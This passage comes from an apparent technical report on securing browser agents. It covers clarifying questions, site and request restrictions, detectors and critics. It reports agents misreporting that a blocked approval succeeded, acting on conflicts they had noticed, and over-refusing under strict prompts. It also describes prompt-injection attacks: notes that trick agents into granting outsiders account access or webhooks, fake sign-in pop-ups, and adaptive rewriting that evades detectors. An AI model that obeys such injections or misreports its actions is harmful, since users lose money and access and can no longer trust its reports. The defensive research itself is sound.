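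| What the search returned | Earlier agents that acted | Newest models that acted |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Both matching records | 20% | 0% |
| One of the two, and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| One of the two, and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of the two, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |

Many earlier agents acted on the record in view even though the search results showed another. The newest models always opened the second record and then did not act. But when nothing they could read indicated a second record, they acted almost as often as when there was only one. Zhao and colleagues prove that any agent will act without asking equally often with one match as with two if everything it can read is the same in both cases.

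A vague warning that other reservations may match doesn't solve the problem. It also stopped the newest models when only one reservation existed, which would be a false block.

A user's false claim can make matters worse. When the request ended with "There is only one", which the count contradicted, reliable earlier agents acted 78% of the time, up from 65%. They were better at checking claims about the record they were about to change. When a user wrongly said that a folder was empty, agents acted in 28% of runs, compared with 67% when the user said nothing about it.

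The researchers then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a simulated shop. When the shop's lookup tool returned only the second customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. A lookup that required the street address before returning any account prevented these errors, and agents completed as many tasks as they did without the second customer. The simulated users always knew their address and gave it truthfully.

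A website may also leave some matches out of view. A search box may suggest only one contact even when others match, and a list may continue on the next page. The layer should treat a match as unique only if the page shows the complete list or gives a total of one. Otherwise the agent should open the rest of the list or ask the user for a detail that would distinguish the matches.

### When the command and the screen conflict

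Sometimes nothing on the screen matches the command, or the command contradicts itself. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on both problems using screenshots from phone apps. Some instructions contradicted their own goal, such as an instruction to click "Delete" to save a file. Others referred to something that wasn't on the screen, such as a red button when every button was blue. The agent was supposed to stop and report the conflict.

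Most models chose the right action for more than 70% of normal instructions but rarely stopped when an instruction was contradictory or didn't fit the screen. GPT-5 stopped for 4.4% of the contradictory instructions and 1.1% of those that didn't fit the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped for 31.5% and 11.5%. Some agents never checked whether the instruction made sense, while others mentioned the conflict and clicked anyway.

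An added prompt telling GPT-5 to check whether the instruction was feasible raised its figures to 50.6% and 48.4% without affecting its performance on normal instructions. The researchers also built ConflictGuard, which combines such a prompt with a change to the model's internal activity. They compared that activity on matched pairs of normal and conflicting instructions to find the pattern typical of a conflict. When a new instruction produces that pattern, ConflictGuard shifts the model's activity towards stopping. With ConflictGuard, Qwen3-VL-32B stopped for 84.2% of contradictory instructions and 71.4% of those that didn't fit the screen, while its score on normal instructions fell by one point.

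These were single screens with conflicts that other models wrote, so the rates may not carry over to long tasks on real sites. ConflictGuard also requires access to the model's internals, which developers who use commercial models rarely have. These developers can still have the model report any conflict in a separate field, and use ordinary code to block the click whenever that field isn't empty. This would stop agents that notice a conflict but act anyway.

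### Asking a question the user can answer

Zhang and colleagues consider a question valuable only if the conversation doesn't already contain the answer, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it, and the user can supply it. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) includes a set of agent instructions that applies the same idea to websites. The agent should explore the page first, not ask for anything visible there, and ask one specific question if the task is still ambiguous.

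The agent should ask only for the missing value. If it doesn't know which Sam to pay, it shouldn't ask the user to repeat the whole command, because it could then mishear an amount it got right the first time. If it hears each value correctly 95% of the time, it will get all three repeated values right only about 86% of the time. A vague question such as "Anything else?" may not get a useful answer. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its simulated user to answer such questions with "No, that's all."

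When the agent finds several matches, it should offer them by name, with enough detail to tell them apart, and let the user reject them all. "Did you mean Sam?" is useless, and so is "Sam P. or Sam P.?" if the contacts are Sam Patel and Sam Price. In the simulated shop, the two newest models changed an account 14 times after raising doubts about it. None of these changes followed an answer that identified the account, and ten followed an answer that could not have identified it.

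Listing options can also reveal private information. When the shop's lookup returned both customers with partly hidden addresses, agents often read out the other customer's street name. This matters less when the options are the user's own contacts, but an agent that handles other people's records should ask for a detail and check it instead of listing the candidates.

### Using the answer

The asking rule assumes that the answer removes the doubt. If asking corrects a wrong reading only with probability r, it reduces the expected loss by r(1 − p)L and is worthwhile only if this exceeds c. If an agent asks and then ignores the answer, r is zero, and the question takes up the user's time without reducing the expected loss.

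*PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows that asking the user questions may not help on its own. The researchers gave browser agents 74 tasks, which simulated users requested in their own words, often leaving out details. Only 24% of the agents' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had omitted. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting did not improve its average completion score on these requests (42.1%, compared with 43.4% when it wasn't forced to ask). When a reworded request lowered an agent's score, the agent had usually tried to do what the user asked and got it wrong.

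Asking questions can help much more. In a simulated telecom support test where users held back details until the agent asked for them, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra scored 31.9 points higher when it could ask questions. It needed only 1.6 questions per task, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained only 5.5 points.

The layer can make sure an answer takes effect by storing it as part of the command. Once the user says "Patel", the layer should record "payee: Sam Patel", discard any payee the agent has already selected, and recheck the form, as it would after a spoken correction. Zhang and colleagues built an agent that stores the user's replies word for word and lets the model add to them but not rewrite them. It stores facts from tools separately so that it doesn't mistake them for what the user wants.

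### When the agent asks too much

Asking needless questions is also a failure. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, flags agents that repeat a question, ask for something the task already states, or ask many questions for little improvement. Users who are asked too many questions may also start answering without thinking, as they do with approval prompts.

Zhang and colleagues used an AI judge to score how hard each question was to read and whether it was worth asking. Two annotators then compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. When they had a preference, they found the conversation whose questions scored worse more tiring 75% of the time. Question length predicted their choice little better than chance, which suggests that developers should remove needless questions before shortening the rest.

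A general instruction to be careful can make an agent ask too often. Liu and colleagues added a strict instruction to refuse or ask whenever a request failed any of several checks. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been acting too readily, went from handling 40.1% of pairs correctly to 62.9%. Claude Opus 4.7, which was already cautious, fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, and it held back on 40.7% of the tasks it should have carried out, up from 18.8%. Developers have to test such a prompt on both clear and unclear commands, and test it again after changing the model.

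Another option is to limit how many questions an agent can ask. Across eight models, Zhang and colleagues found that allowing one to three questions per task reduced the burden on users by 36% to 73%. The limits preserved only 49% to 80% of the improvement that came from asking questions. They preserved more of the total score, 86% to 94%, because agents earned much of it without asking anything.

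Agents can also ask too many questions and still miss what matters. In the same study's shopping tasks, agents with no limit on questions learned only 31.1% of the requirements that users had withheld. *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that agents seldom asked when it was unclear what they were allowed to do.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent that reached its limit on questions had to continue without asking, although confirmations that the shop or airline required didn't count towards the limit. That is acceptable for choosing a mug, but if the agent still doesn't know which Sam to pay when its questions run out, the layer should stop the payment and leave the choice to the user.

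## Limiting the sites and actions an agent can reach

Limits on which sites an agent can visit and what it can do there still hold after a web page has fooled the model. If ordinary code blocks every payment except $15 to Sam Patel, a stranger's comment on a page may persuade the model to try a different payment, but the attempt will fail.

How much a restriction protects the user depends on how closely it fits the task. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up the lunch bill on the restaurant's website and then pay Sam. The table lists restrictions from coarse to fine, and each one stops the attack that the one above it lets through.

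| What the layer restricts | Rule for this task | Attack it stops | Attack it lets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Open only the restaurant's site and the payment site | Sending the user's contacts to an attacker's site | Posting the contacts in a review on the restaurant's site |
| Reading and writing | Read both sites, but click and type only on the payment site | Posting the contacts in a review | Changing the password of the payment account |
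| Kinds of request | On the payment site, only search the contacts and send money | Changing the password | Paying the stranger |
| Values in a request | Pay $15 to Sam Patel, once | Paying the stranger | None of these, but a misheard amount would still go through |

### Lists of sites

An allowlist is safer than a list of forbidden sites because an attacker can register a new address at any time. A blocklist is still useful for sites where the agent should never act, such as an employer's payroll system. Google's *Gemini in Chrome* names settings that let administrators specify both kinds of list for auto browse, the feature that lets Google's Gemini model operate the browser. Some kinds of address are suspicious enough to block regardless of the site. The source code of Chromium (2025), the open-source browser behind Chrome, includes bare numerical addresses and lookalike domains among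 its reasons for blocking the agent.

The layer has to check where the browser goes, not just which address the agent asks for. Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *CELLMATE*, tried to keep an agent away from Hacker News by blocking direct navigation to it, but the agent searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Redirects cause the same problem, as in LayerX's game.

The layer can immediately allow moves within the same origin and to sites on the allowlist, refuse those to sites on the blocklist, and save the slower check by a model or the user for the rest. It also has to let pages load images and scripts from other addresses, or many sites will break, but that doesn't mean the agent should be able to open those addresses and act there.

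### Reading and writing: Chrome's origin sets

Parker describes a design for Chrome, called Agent Origin Sets, that gives the agent separate permissions to read and to write:

1. The model that plans the agent's actions proposes the origins it wants to use.
2. A gating function, which never sees page content, decides which of these are relevant to the task.
3. The browser keeps two sets of approved origins for the session. The agent can only read content from the read-only origins, but it can also click and type on the read-writable ones.
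4. The browser withholds content from all other origins. If a page contains an advert in a frame from an unapproved origin, the model doesn't see the advert.
5. Before the agent opens a page on a new origin, a variant of Chrome's critic checks that the origin is relevant. The same check applies when a page sends the browser to a new origin by itself.
6. If the model wrote the address, fixed code also checks that it is a known, public one.

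Without the last step, an agent with read-only access to a site could still be tricked into leaking the user's contacts by adding them to the end of a web address.

The two sets greatly reduce the number of ways data can leak between sites. If a user is signed in to ten sites, an unrestricted agent could carry data from any of them to any of the other nine, a total of 90 routes. In the lunch task, the agent can read two sites and write to one, so the only route is from the restaurant's site to the payment site.

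An attacker may still be able to influence the gating function indirectly. The planning model proposes origins after reading untrusted pages, so a page might lead it to propose a harmful site with a relevant-sounding name. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found it unclear how Chrome determines relevance and how well the decision withstands malicious input.

According to Parker, the first version of Chrome's design tracked only the read-writable set, so it had no separate list of sites that the agent could read but not change. Google launched auto browse on January 28, 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026), and later opened it to some business users in the United States. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome around the time of the launch, Gemini still read frames from other origins. Their test doesn't show whether the origin limits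 applied to those requests or whether the gating function had judged the frames relevant.

Chromium's source code contains switches that make the browser confirm a move to a new origin with either a server or the user. Another switch turns on a trial mode that only logs the server's answer. The code does not show which of these switches are on for users. In August, Berschadski (2026) repeated in *Future Mode Part 2* that Chrome limits the agent to origins relevant to the task, but did not mention a read-only set. It is therefore unclear whether Google has shipped that part of the design. Google now recommends that other developers also limit their agents to relevant origins.

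### Kinds of request: ceLLMate

Permission to write on a site can cover anything from adding an item to a cart to deleting the account. Meng and colleagues built ceLLMate, a browser extension that separates these actions by checking the requests the browser sends. Rules about requests are less fragile than rules about clicks because requests have a more stable meaning, while the same point on the screen may be "Save" on one page and "Delete" on the next. On the software-development site GitLab, for example, a POST request to one address adds a key that gives its holder access to the user's account.

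The extension has to know what each request does. Meng and colleagues propose that a site's developers publish an agent sitemap, a file that matches each security-relevant request to a named action. Developers or other trusted parties then write policies for these actions. The researchers give a partial example for Amazon:

| Request | Action | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| GET, to the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
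| POST, to the cart address | UpdateCart | Allow |
| POST, to the order address | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is no more than a set limit |

Suppose a user asks the agent to view the Amazon cart and check out if the total is under $50. ceLLMate handles the request in four steps:

1. A language model determines from the user's words which sites the task needs, in this case only Amazon.
2. The model selects the smallest sufficient set of policies, here the ones for viewing the cart and placing an order, and sets the limit to $50. It sees only the user's request and the policies, so a web page can't influence the choice.
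3. The user reviews the policies, corrects them if necessary and confirms them. They then stay fixed unless the user changes them.
4. When the browser tries to send the order, the extension compares the total with the limit and either lets the request through or blocks it.

Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so to enforce a spending limit, the extension has to read the total from the checkout page beforehand. If the agent changes a quantity and orders before the page updates, the extension may check an old total. The researchers therefore slow the agent down so that each action can take effect before the next. An agent could also place two $49 orders without breaking a $50 limit, so the policy may need to limit the number of orders too.

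The researchers tested how well models select policies on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks. Three models from 2025 chose exactly the right set at least 94% of the time in every category. They did less well on 32 shopping tasks where they also had to fill in values such as a price limit, getting both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. The user's review in the third step is meant to catch the remaining errors.

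To test enforcement, Meng and colleagues assumed that an attacker already had full control of the agent. They scripted 12 attacks on GitLab, such as deleting a project or giving the attacker access to it, while the user's task required only reading and writing in a discussion thread. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Every attack needed an action that the policy did not permit, so the test shows that enforcement works, but not how many realistic attacks it would stop. For example, ceLLMate would not have blocked an abusive comment in the thread, because the policy permitted writing there.

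The extension adds little delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it, 14.94 seconds (7.25% longer) with a sitemap of 100 entries, and 16.02 seconds (15% longer) with 300 entries. An agent usually spends much longer waiting for the model to choose its next action.

ceLLMate doesn't check data that a page sends over a WebSocket, a type of open connection that many sites use for live updates. A shared document that saves edits this way would escape the policy. If a sitemap leaves out a dangerous request, users have no more protection against it than they had before.

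### Values in a request: a check at the service

A policy that permits approvals in general doesn't specify which approval the user wants. In the experiment where a two-sentence note led agents to change the user's account, Hossen tested a check on the exact values. Both kinds of change in the experiment would have given an outsider lasting access.

In the first scenario, the user asked for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. The note claimed that work could not continue until someone cleared an access review, and said to choose the default positive option. The link led to a page on another origin, where the "Approve access" button gave an outside application access to the user's account. In the second scenario, the user asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide. The note contained instructions to add a webhook, a setting that makes a service send an account's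 events to a chosen web address, and gave an outsider's address.

All 73 undefended attacks succeeded. Agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 gave 53 approvals and registered 20 webhooks. In 92 runs where the page carried no attack note, no agent attempted the change. The agents gave the approvals even though the approval page displayed an access code containing the word "privileged" and, in 10 of the runs, also carried an instruction to review the details first.

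The perfect success rate depends on the model and the wording. On an earlier version of the pages, GPT-5.4 approved access in 4 of 10 runs. When Hossen made the note less direct and moved it into small print, GPT-5.4 never approved access, but Claude Haiku 4.5 still did in 4 of 10 runs.

When given the instruction that still let 7 of 10 attacks through, Claude Haiku 4.5 also failed to complete one of 10 approvals the user had requested.

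Hossen then put the rule into the code that carries out the change on the service. Before the agent opens any page, this gate receives the combinations of values that the task permits. For an approval, each combination consists of the application, the account and the extent of access. For a webhook, it is the full web address. If the task is only to produce a summary, no combination is permitted.

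Agents often tried again after a rejection, and the gate rejected all 103 of their attempts over the 70 attack runs. The attacked tasks permitted no changes, so a gate that refused everything would have scored the same. The gate also never blocked a change the user had asked for, which is more informative.

In a harder test, the task and the page differed only in the account. The user authorised access to Billing Workspace Archive, but the page requested access to Billing Workspace. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the wrong account in all 5 runs, and the gate rejected every attempt. GPT-5.5 detected the difference in all 8 of its runs and did not approve access. A gate that checked only the application's name would have allowed the wrong approvals.

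The check makes several demands on the service:

- The service has to recognise that an agent is operating the session.
- It has to receive the permitted values from the user's side, through a channel that web pages can't write to.
- It has to compare every value that matters, including the extent of the access, which the outside application chooses. Hossen's gate compared this only with the service's own record, not with the task.
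- It has to repeat the check on every attempt and apply it to every other route to the same change.
- For an approval, it has to look up the application and account in its record of the pending request, because the browser's request may not contain them.

An organisation that runs agents on its own applications can meet these demands because it controls both the agents and the applications. The developer of a general web agent needs the site's cooperation, unless the request contains all the values, in which case a check in the browser is enough.

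The gate can also block something the user wants. If the user asked the agent to "complete any pending setup tasks", the gate would reject even a legitimate webhook, because the request names no web address. The user would have to repeat the request with the address. The service should report such a rejection to the user directly, because in two of the attack runs that the gate stopped, the agent's final answer falsely claimed that the approval had gone through.

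### Permission files that websites publish

Websites may also want to limit what agents do. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose that each site publish a file called agent-permissions.json at a standard address. Their examples include these rules:

- Agents must not click elements that the site has marked as off limits.
- They may click "Post" at most ten times an hour.
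- They need a person's confirmation before following links.
- If they create an account, they must add "_bot" to the username.

The file can also direct agents to an interface for software, which is usually more reliable than clicking through pages.

The proposal builds on robots.txt, a file that websites have used since 1994 to tell search engines and other crawlers which pages to avoid. The major search engines follow it, but many programs that collect data from websites do not. Agents could also ignore a permission file, but Marro and colleagues argue that it would still let sites welcome agents that comply and concentrate on blocking the others.

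An agent's developer can make some of the rules binding by having the browser software check the file before each click, and the researchers wrote a Python library for this. Rules in ordinary language, such as the one about usernames, have to go into the model's prompt, and the model may not follow them. A hostile site could also use such a rule as a prompt injection, so the agent should treat the file as untrusted.

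A validation layer should use a permission file only to narrow what the agent can do, because a site's permission to click "Pay" doesn't show that the user wants to pay.

### Keeping passwords out of the model's reach

An agent can sign in to a site without knowing the password. In Chrome, the agent asks the user for permission to sign in through Google Password Manager. Parker writes that the model has no direct access to the stored passwords, so an attacker can't simply persuade it to reveal one.

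A more general method gives the model a placeholder instead of the secret. The system in *SPIDES* can handle login details this way:

1. The software around the model stores the password with a list of the origins that may receive it. The model sees only a name such as "var_3".
2. The model asks to type var_3 into the password box.
3. The software checks whether the page's origin is on the list. If so, it types the real password. If not, it asks the user.

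A fake bank page at a different address would fail an address check even if the model misidentified it as the real page. The model can request access to a hidden value, but the software then limits where the agent can send data.

The layer also has to hide the password from the agent after typing it, because Claude for Chrome and Atlas's Agent Mode could both read passwords displayed only as dots. It has to hide one-time codes too, because Comet fetched them from the user's email in Brave's attack.

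Hiding the password from the agent prevents an attacker from stealing it and using it long after the task has ended. It does not limit what the agent can do once signed in, because the session cookie is enough to pay a stranger.

### Hostile comments on a permitted site

Rules about origins don't help with the comment under Sam's payment, because it is on a site that the agent has to use. SOPGuard, a defence that Wang and colleagues built, labels everything the agent reads with its origin, passes the labels on to whatever the model writes, and prompts the user before any of it goes to a different origin. On the researchers' own benchmark, it reduced forbidden transfers to zero and increased running time by only 2.07% to 5.79%. But it would not prompt the user when the hostile comment and the payment form are on the same site.

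*SPIDES* reports that 53.2% to 73.2% of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model, in a test that included attacks within a single site. The test assumed the worst case, in which the attacker chose the model's output as soon as the model had read any untrusted text. The figures therefore measure how much SOPGuard can stop without any help from the model, not how often real attacks would succeed.

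The system in *SPIDES* stopped every attack in the same test and completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks. It replaces untrusted text with placeholders, just as it does with passwords, so the agent can see that a comment exists but not what it contains. A separate model that can't take actions may read the comment and summarise it into another placeholder. For this to work, each site's operator has to label which parts of a page come from outsiders. The researchers tested the system on 28 websites that they built and labelled themselves.

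*Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) describes a defence that needs no labels from the site. A language model decides whether the task needs each button, link or form field, and Prismata disables the ones it doesn't need. The model sees only the task, the element and the elements that enclose it in the page's code, so a comment elsewhere on the page can't influence the decision. Prismata also looks for signs of outside content, such as a "Reviews" heading, and either removes that content or lets the agent read it but not click anything inside it.

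In the main tests, Prismata lowered the attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. The agent's completion rate on harmless tasks fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. Because the agent failed most of these tasks even without the defence, this result gives little indication of how much the defence would lower a better agent's completion rate. Villa and Tan estimate that about 0.1% of the paths they examined in a sample of more than 1,500 popular sites would still expose the deciding model to untrusted text.

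Prismata can't stop an attack that uses only what the task requires. A fake review can still lead an agent to buy the wrong product if the user asked for the best-reviewed one. When the task is to pay Sam, the "Send" button has to work, and only a check on the payee can stop the agent from using it to pay a stranger.

### Tasks whose sites are unknown in advance

Some tasks don't specify a site. If a user says "purchase a coffee maker", ceLLMate grants no access until the user names a shop. This is safe but inconvenient, and the researchers' models didn't always detect that a site was missing. Given a task that mentioned the product page for a Sony television but no site, they often chose sony.com. Chrome's design instead adds sites as the agent finds them, so the restriction depends on correctly judging whether each site is relevant to the task.

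Separating reading from writing makes this choice easier. An agent could compare coffee makers on many sites in a signed-out browser session, then ask the user before acting on the site of the shop it chooses. The question should show the site's full web address, because an attacker can push a fake site up the search results, as in the licence-key scam that Zscaler found.

### Who writes the policies

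Writing fine-grained restrictions requires knowing what a site's requests do. Meng and colleagues expect the restrictions to come from the site's developers, a company's administrators or independent maintainers like those who keep lists for ad blockers. The work is substantial because someone has to map the site's functions and update the map whenever the site changes. The researchers wrote a sitemap for 51 of GitLab's functions by hand, while GitLab documents about 190. Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that such a system depends on correct policies and burdens web developers. A site that wants to keep agents out, as Amazon wanted to keep out Perplexity's, has little reason to do this work.

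A model can write or select the rules instead, as in Chrome and Prismata. This covers far more sites, but the model will make some mistakes, and users may not be able to notice them on an unfamiliar site.

The developer of a validation layer only has to write exact rules for the few committing actions that users need most. The layer can block or question all others, so the developer doesn't need a complete map of every site. On the payment site, the first rule would cover the request that sends money and would fix the payee, the amount and the number of payments.

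## Checking each proposed action against the user's request

Even with limits on sites and requests, the agent can take actions that the task allows but the user doesn't want. The agent needs the "Send" button to pay Sam, so the layer has to judge each click on it. It can run four checks before the browser acts. A critic judges the action, a detector scans the page for injected instructions, a state check looks for unwanted extras such as a pre-ticked box, and a change check tests whether the page has changed since the agent read it.

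### The critic

Parker calls Chrome's critic the User Alignment Critic. It judges each action from a description alone, without seeing the page.

If the critic vetoes a payment to the stranger's account, it gives feedback to the main model, which makes a new plan. After repeated failures, the main model can return control to the user.

A layer should limit the number of new plans, because each one gives a misled agent another chance to get a bad action approved. If the critic wrongly approved 5% of bad actions, and its errors were independent, it would approve at least one of five bad actions about 23% of the time.

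Because the critic cannot see the page, it may veto a step that the task requires. For example, if the payment site asks the user to confirm a phone number first, that step may look unrelated to paying Sam. The critic can also approve a bad action if the description repeats a misleading button label.

The layer should therefore build the description from facts that code can read, such as the site's address, the payee's account and the amount, preferably taken from the outgoing request. It should leave out the agent's explanation, because agents often repeat an attacker's wording. Parker gives no figures for how often Chrome's critic makes either kind of mistake.

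### The dual-model pattern and CaMeL

Chrome's critic draws on two earlier designs. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two language models. One plans and acts on the user's request. The other, called the quarantined model, reads untrusted content but has no tools. If an email contains an instruction to delete all the user's emails, it may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't delete anything.

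This division protects the choice of actions but not the data they use. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an attacker may still alter a value that the assistant passes to the right tool. CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, prevents this by tracking where each value came from and who may read it. According to Willison, it turns the user's command into steps in a Python-like language and checks each step's inputs and outputs.

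In an invented example, the user says, "Email my lunch receipt to Sam Patel at the address he left under the payment." The stranger has posted a comment there in Sam's name, with a different address.

1. The planning model, which has read only the user's request, writes a short program: find the receipt, read the comments, extract Sam's address, send the receipt to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the receipt and the comments.
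3. The quarantined model reads the comments and returns the stranger's address. The interpreter stores it without showing the comments to the planning model.
4. The interpreter labels both values, as in the table below.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy compares the recipient with the people who may read the receipt. The stranger's address is not among them, so the policy refuses.

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
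|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The user's files | The user, and Sam Patel at the address in the user's contacts |
| Address | Comments on the payment site | Anyone who can see the payment |

With the dual-model pattern alone, the email would reach the stranger, because every step was part of the plan. CaMeL's policy would refuse the stranger's address, but it would also refuse a new address that really was Sam's, so the user would have to approve that address.

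CaMeL stopped nearly all the injection attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, while completing a comparable share of tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). It is harder to apply to a web agent, which often has to look at the page before it can choose its next step. Chrome's main model reads untrusted pages, so isolating the critic protects the critic's verdict but not the main model's plan.

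### Scanning the page for injections

A detector examines what the agent reads rather than the actions it proposes. Chrome runs one on every page while the main model plans, and blocks any action based on content the detector classifies as a deliberate attack.

In *BrowseSafe*, Perplexity researchers Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) published a detector and 14,719 web pages for testing it. They built the pages from anonymised real content and put injections in some of them. They also added harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and HTML comments, to pages with and without injections, so that a detector couldn't score well by flagging any page with hidden text.

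The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 11,039 of the pages and tested it on the other 3,680. Precision is the share of flagged pages that contain an injection, and recall is the share of injected pages that are flagged. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | Typical time per page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
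| BrowseSafe | 97.8% | 84.1% | 0.904 | Under 1 second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longest reasoning | 93.5% | 80.1% | 0.863 | 23–36 seconds across settings |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 93.0% | 79.2% | 0.855 | About 2 seconds |
| PromptGuard-2, larger version | 98.3% | 22.1% | 0.360 | 0.19 seconds |

BrowseSafe missed about one injected page in six and, judging from its scores, flagged about 1.7% of harmless pages. Its F1 fell to 0.788 when the researchers tested it on ways of placing an injection that they had left out of training, but there was no such drop on new websites.

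Polite wording also helps an attacker here. The detectors in the study averaged 84.9% accuracy on explicit commands but 74.6% on injections disguised as ordinary page text. The comment under Sam's payment could easily be disguised this way.

When BrowseSafe flags a page, the software replaces the page's content with a notice that it has blocked something. The agent can then change course instead of assuming the page failed to load and trying again. The notice leaves out the details of the attack, so the agent can't be misled by them while explaining the attack to the user.

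Injections are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce many false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined pages that a deployed browser agent had read over about a year. A classifier and a set of keyword patterns flagged nearly 1.1 million distinct pages as possible attacks. Three language models then voted on each page and confirmed an injection on only 58,036, or 5.3%. Blocking every flagged page would therefore have blocked mostly harmless ones, though 5.3% is not the classifier's own precision, because the crude keyword patterns also flagged pages.

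The researchers used the confirmed injections to build pairs of pages that differed only in whether the injection was present, then trained a much smaller detector on them. It reached an F1 of 0.98 on HTML and 0.93 on two simpler text versions of the pages, and flagged 1.4% to 7.4% of harmless pages. GPT-6 Astra, with only a prompt, reached an F1 of about 0.91 and flagged 14% to 15% of harmless pages. The small detector had the advantage of training on pages from the same collection as the test pages.

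Chen and colleagues also gave 15 models each page twice, once to classify and once as part of a task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during the task, it recognised the injection when classifying the same page. This is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even if the layer uses the same model for both jobs.

### Attackers who adapt to the defence

These scores come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can keep rewriting a note until it works. Chen and colleagues measured the difference on seven agents. The original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts per task, rewriting the injection based on the agent's responses, attacks succeeded on 31% of tasks for Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5 and 79% to 95% for the other five. When the attacker's goal was to change something, such as a file or a message,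 the rates for Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 were 8% and 29%. These attacks targeted the agents, so they don't show how well the detector would resist repeated rewriting.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, attacked the defences directly with a pop-up displayed over pictures of ten real websites. The pop-up looked like an ordinary notice, such as a session-expiry message, but its single button led to a fake sign-in page, a permission page or a harmful download. The destination appeared only in the page's code. In the adaptive version, another model used feedback from the defence to redesign the pop-up as many as ten times.

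The table gives the share of runs in which the attack reached its goal. Each range covers two agents, one that selects page elements and one that clicks by coordinates.

| Defence | What it examines | Fixed pop-up | Adapted pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 89–92% | Not applicable |
| WARD-2B, a detector | Page content | 87–92% | 92–96% |
| SnapGuard, a detector | Screenshot | 16–24% | 78–81% |
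| DeAction, a critic | Proposed action and screenshot | 61–70% | 74–88% |

SnapGuard did well against the fixed pop-up largely by accident. Nearly all its alarms came from a test of image complexity, and the plain borders in many screenshots triggered that test.

The result for WARD is more surprising, because its developers had trained it against adaptive attackers. *WARD* (2026) reports that it also withstood attacks written by a different model on different kinds of task. But those attacks were text injections, while a notice about an expired session contains no instruction that looks aimed at an AI. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues retrained WARD on their own pop-ups, it stopped every attack but also flagged 39% to 77% of harmless pop-ups of the same design.

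A real sign-in notice and a fake one can look identical, so even a better-trained agent can't always tell them apart by appearance. Their buttons lead to different places, though, and an allowlist or a password tied to its proper origin can use that difference without judging the wording.

Unlike Google's critic for Chrome, DeAction can see the page, which gives it more context but also lets an attacker design the page to mislead it. On pages without an attack, it raised an alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the agent that selects elements and in 5 of 60 with the other agent. A critic that received the button's destination but no screenshot might have done better against these pop-ups, though nobody tested one.

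The attacks would probably succeed less often against a strong commercial agent. The tested agent and DeAction both ran on a model with only 8 billion parameters, and an agent facing a picture with one working button has little else to click. The researchers did not test BrowseSafe or Chrome's critic.

### Correct clicks with unwanted extras

Suppose the payment form has a pre-ticked box that adds a $3 tip for the site. Clicking "Pay" is the right next step, and the page has no text meant to instruct the agent. The user pays $18, including the tip, if the layer allows the click, but Sam doesn't get paid if the layer blocks it.

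Veer, a defence that Yang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *Before Acting, Change the State*, describe, corrects the form and then lets the agent continue. In this case it would work as follows:

1. A model lists what the user has authorised. Every entry has to quote words from the request, and nothing on a web page can add to the list.
2. When the agent proposes to click "Pay", the model predicts everything the click would commit the user to, including choices left over from earlier steps. It then labels the result authorised, unauthorised or uncertain. If it is uncertain, Veer looks for more evidence and withholds the click if the doubt remains.
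3. The tip is unauthorised, so Veer records what causes the problem (the ticked box), what has to change (the box must be empty) and what must stay as it is (Sam Patel and $15).
4. Veer plans all the corrections before it makes any of them, because experimenting on the live page would itself change things.
5. It carries out the corrections one at a time, checks the effect of each and makes a new plan if something unexpected happens.
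6. Once the form is right, the agent takes over again.

The researchers tested Veer on two benchmarks of dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they might not otherwise make. They compared an agent using Veer with the same agent without a defence, and counted a task as safely completed only if none of the tested tricks succeeded.

| Benchmark | A trick succeeded, without and with Veer | Task safely completed, without and with Veer |
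|---|---|---|
| TrickyArena, one trick at a time (88 cases) | 29.5% and 4.5% | 60.2% and 85.2% |
| TrickyArena, several tricks at once (68 cases) | 54.4% and 14.7% | 38.2% and 67.6% |
| WebDecept (315 cases) | 37.5% and 0.3% | 28.6% and 41.0% |

Much of Veer's benefit comes from correcting the page. In the first set of cases, a version that blocked unauthorised actions but did not correct the page safely completed 50.0% of tasks, less than the agent managed with no defence. In the full version, 32 of the 42 corrections simply turned something off or declined it.

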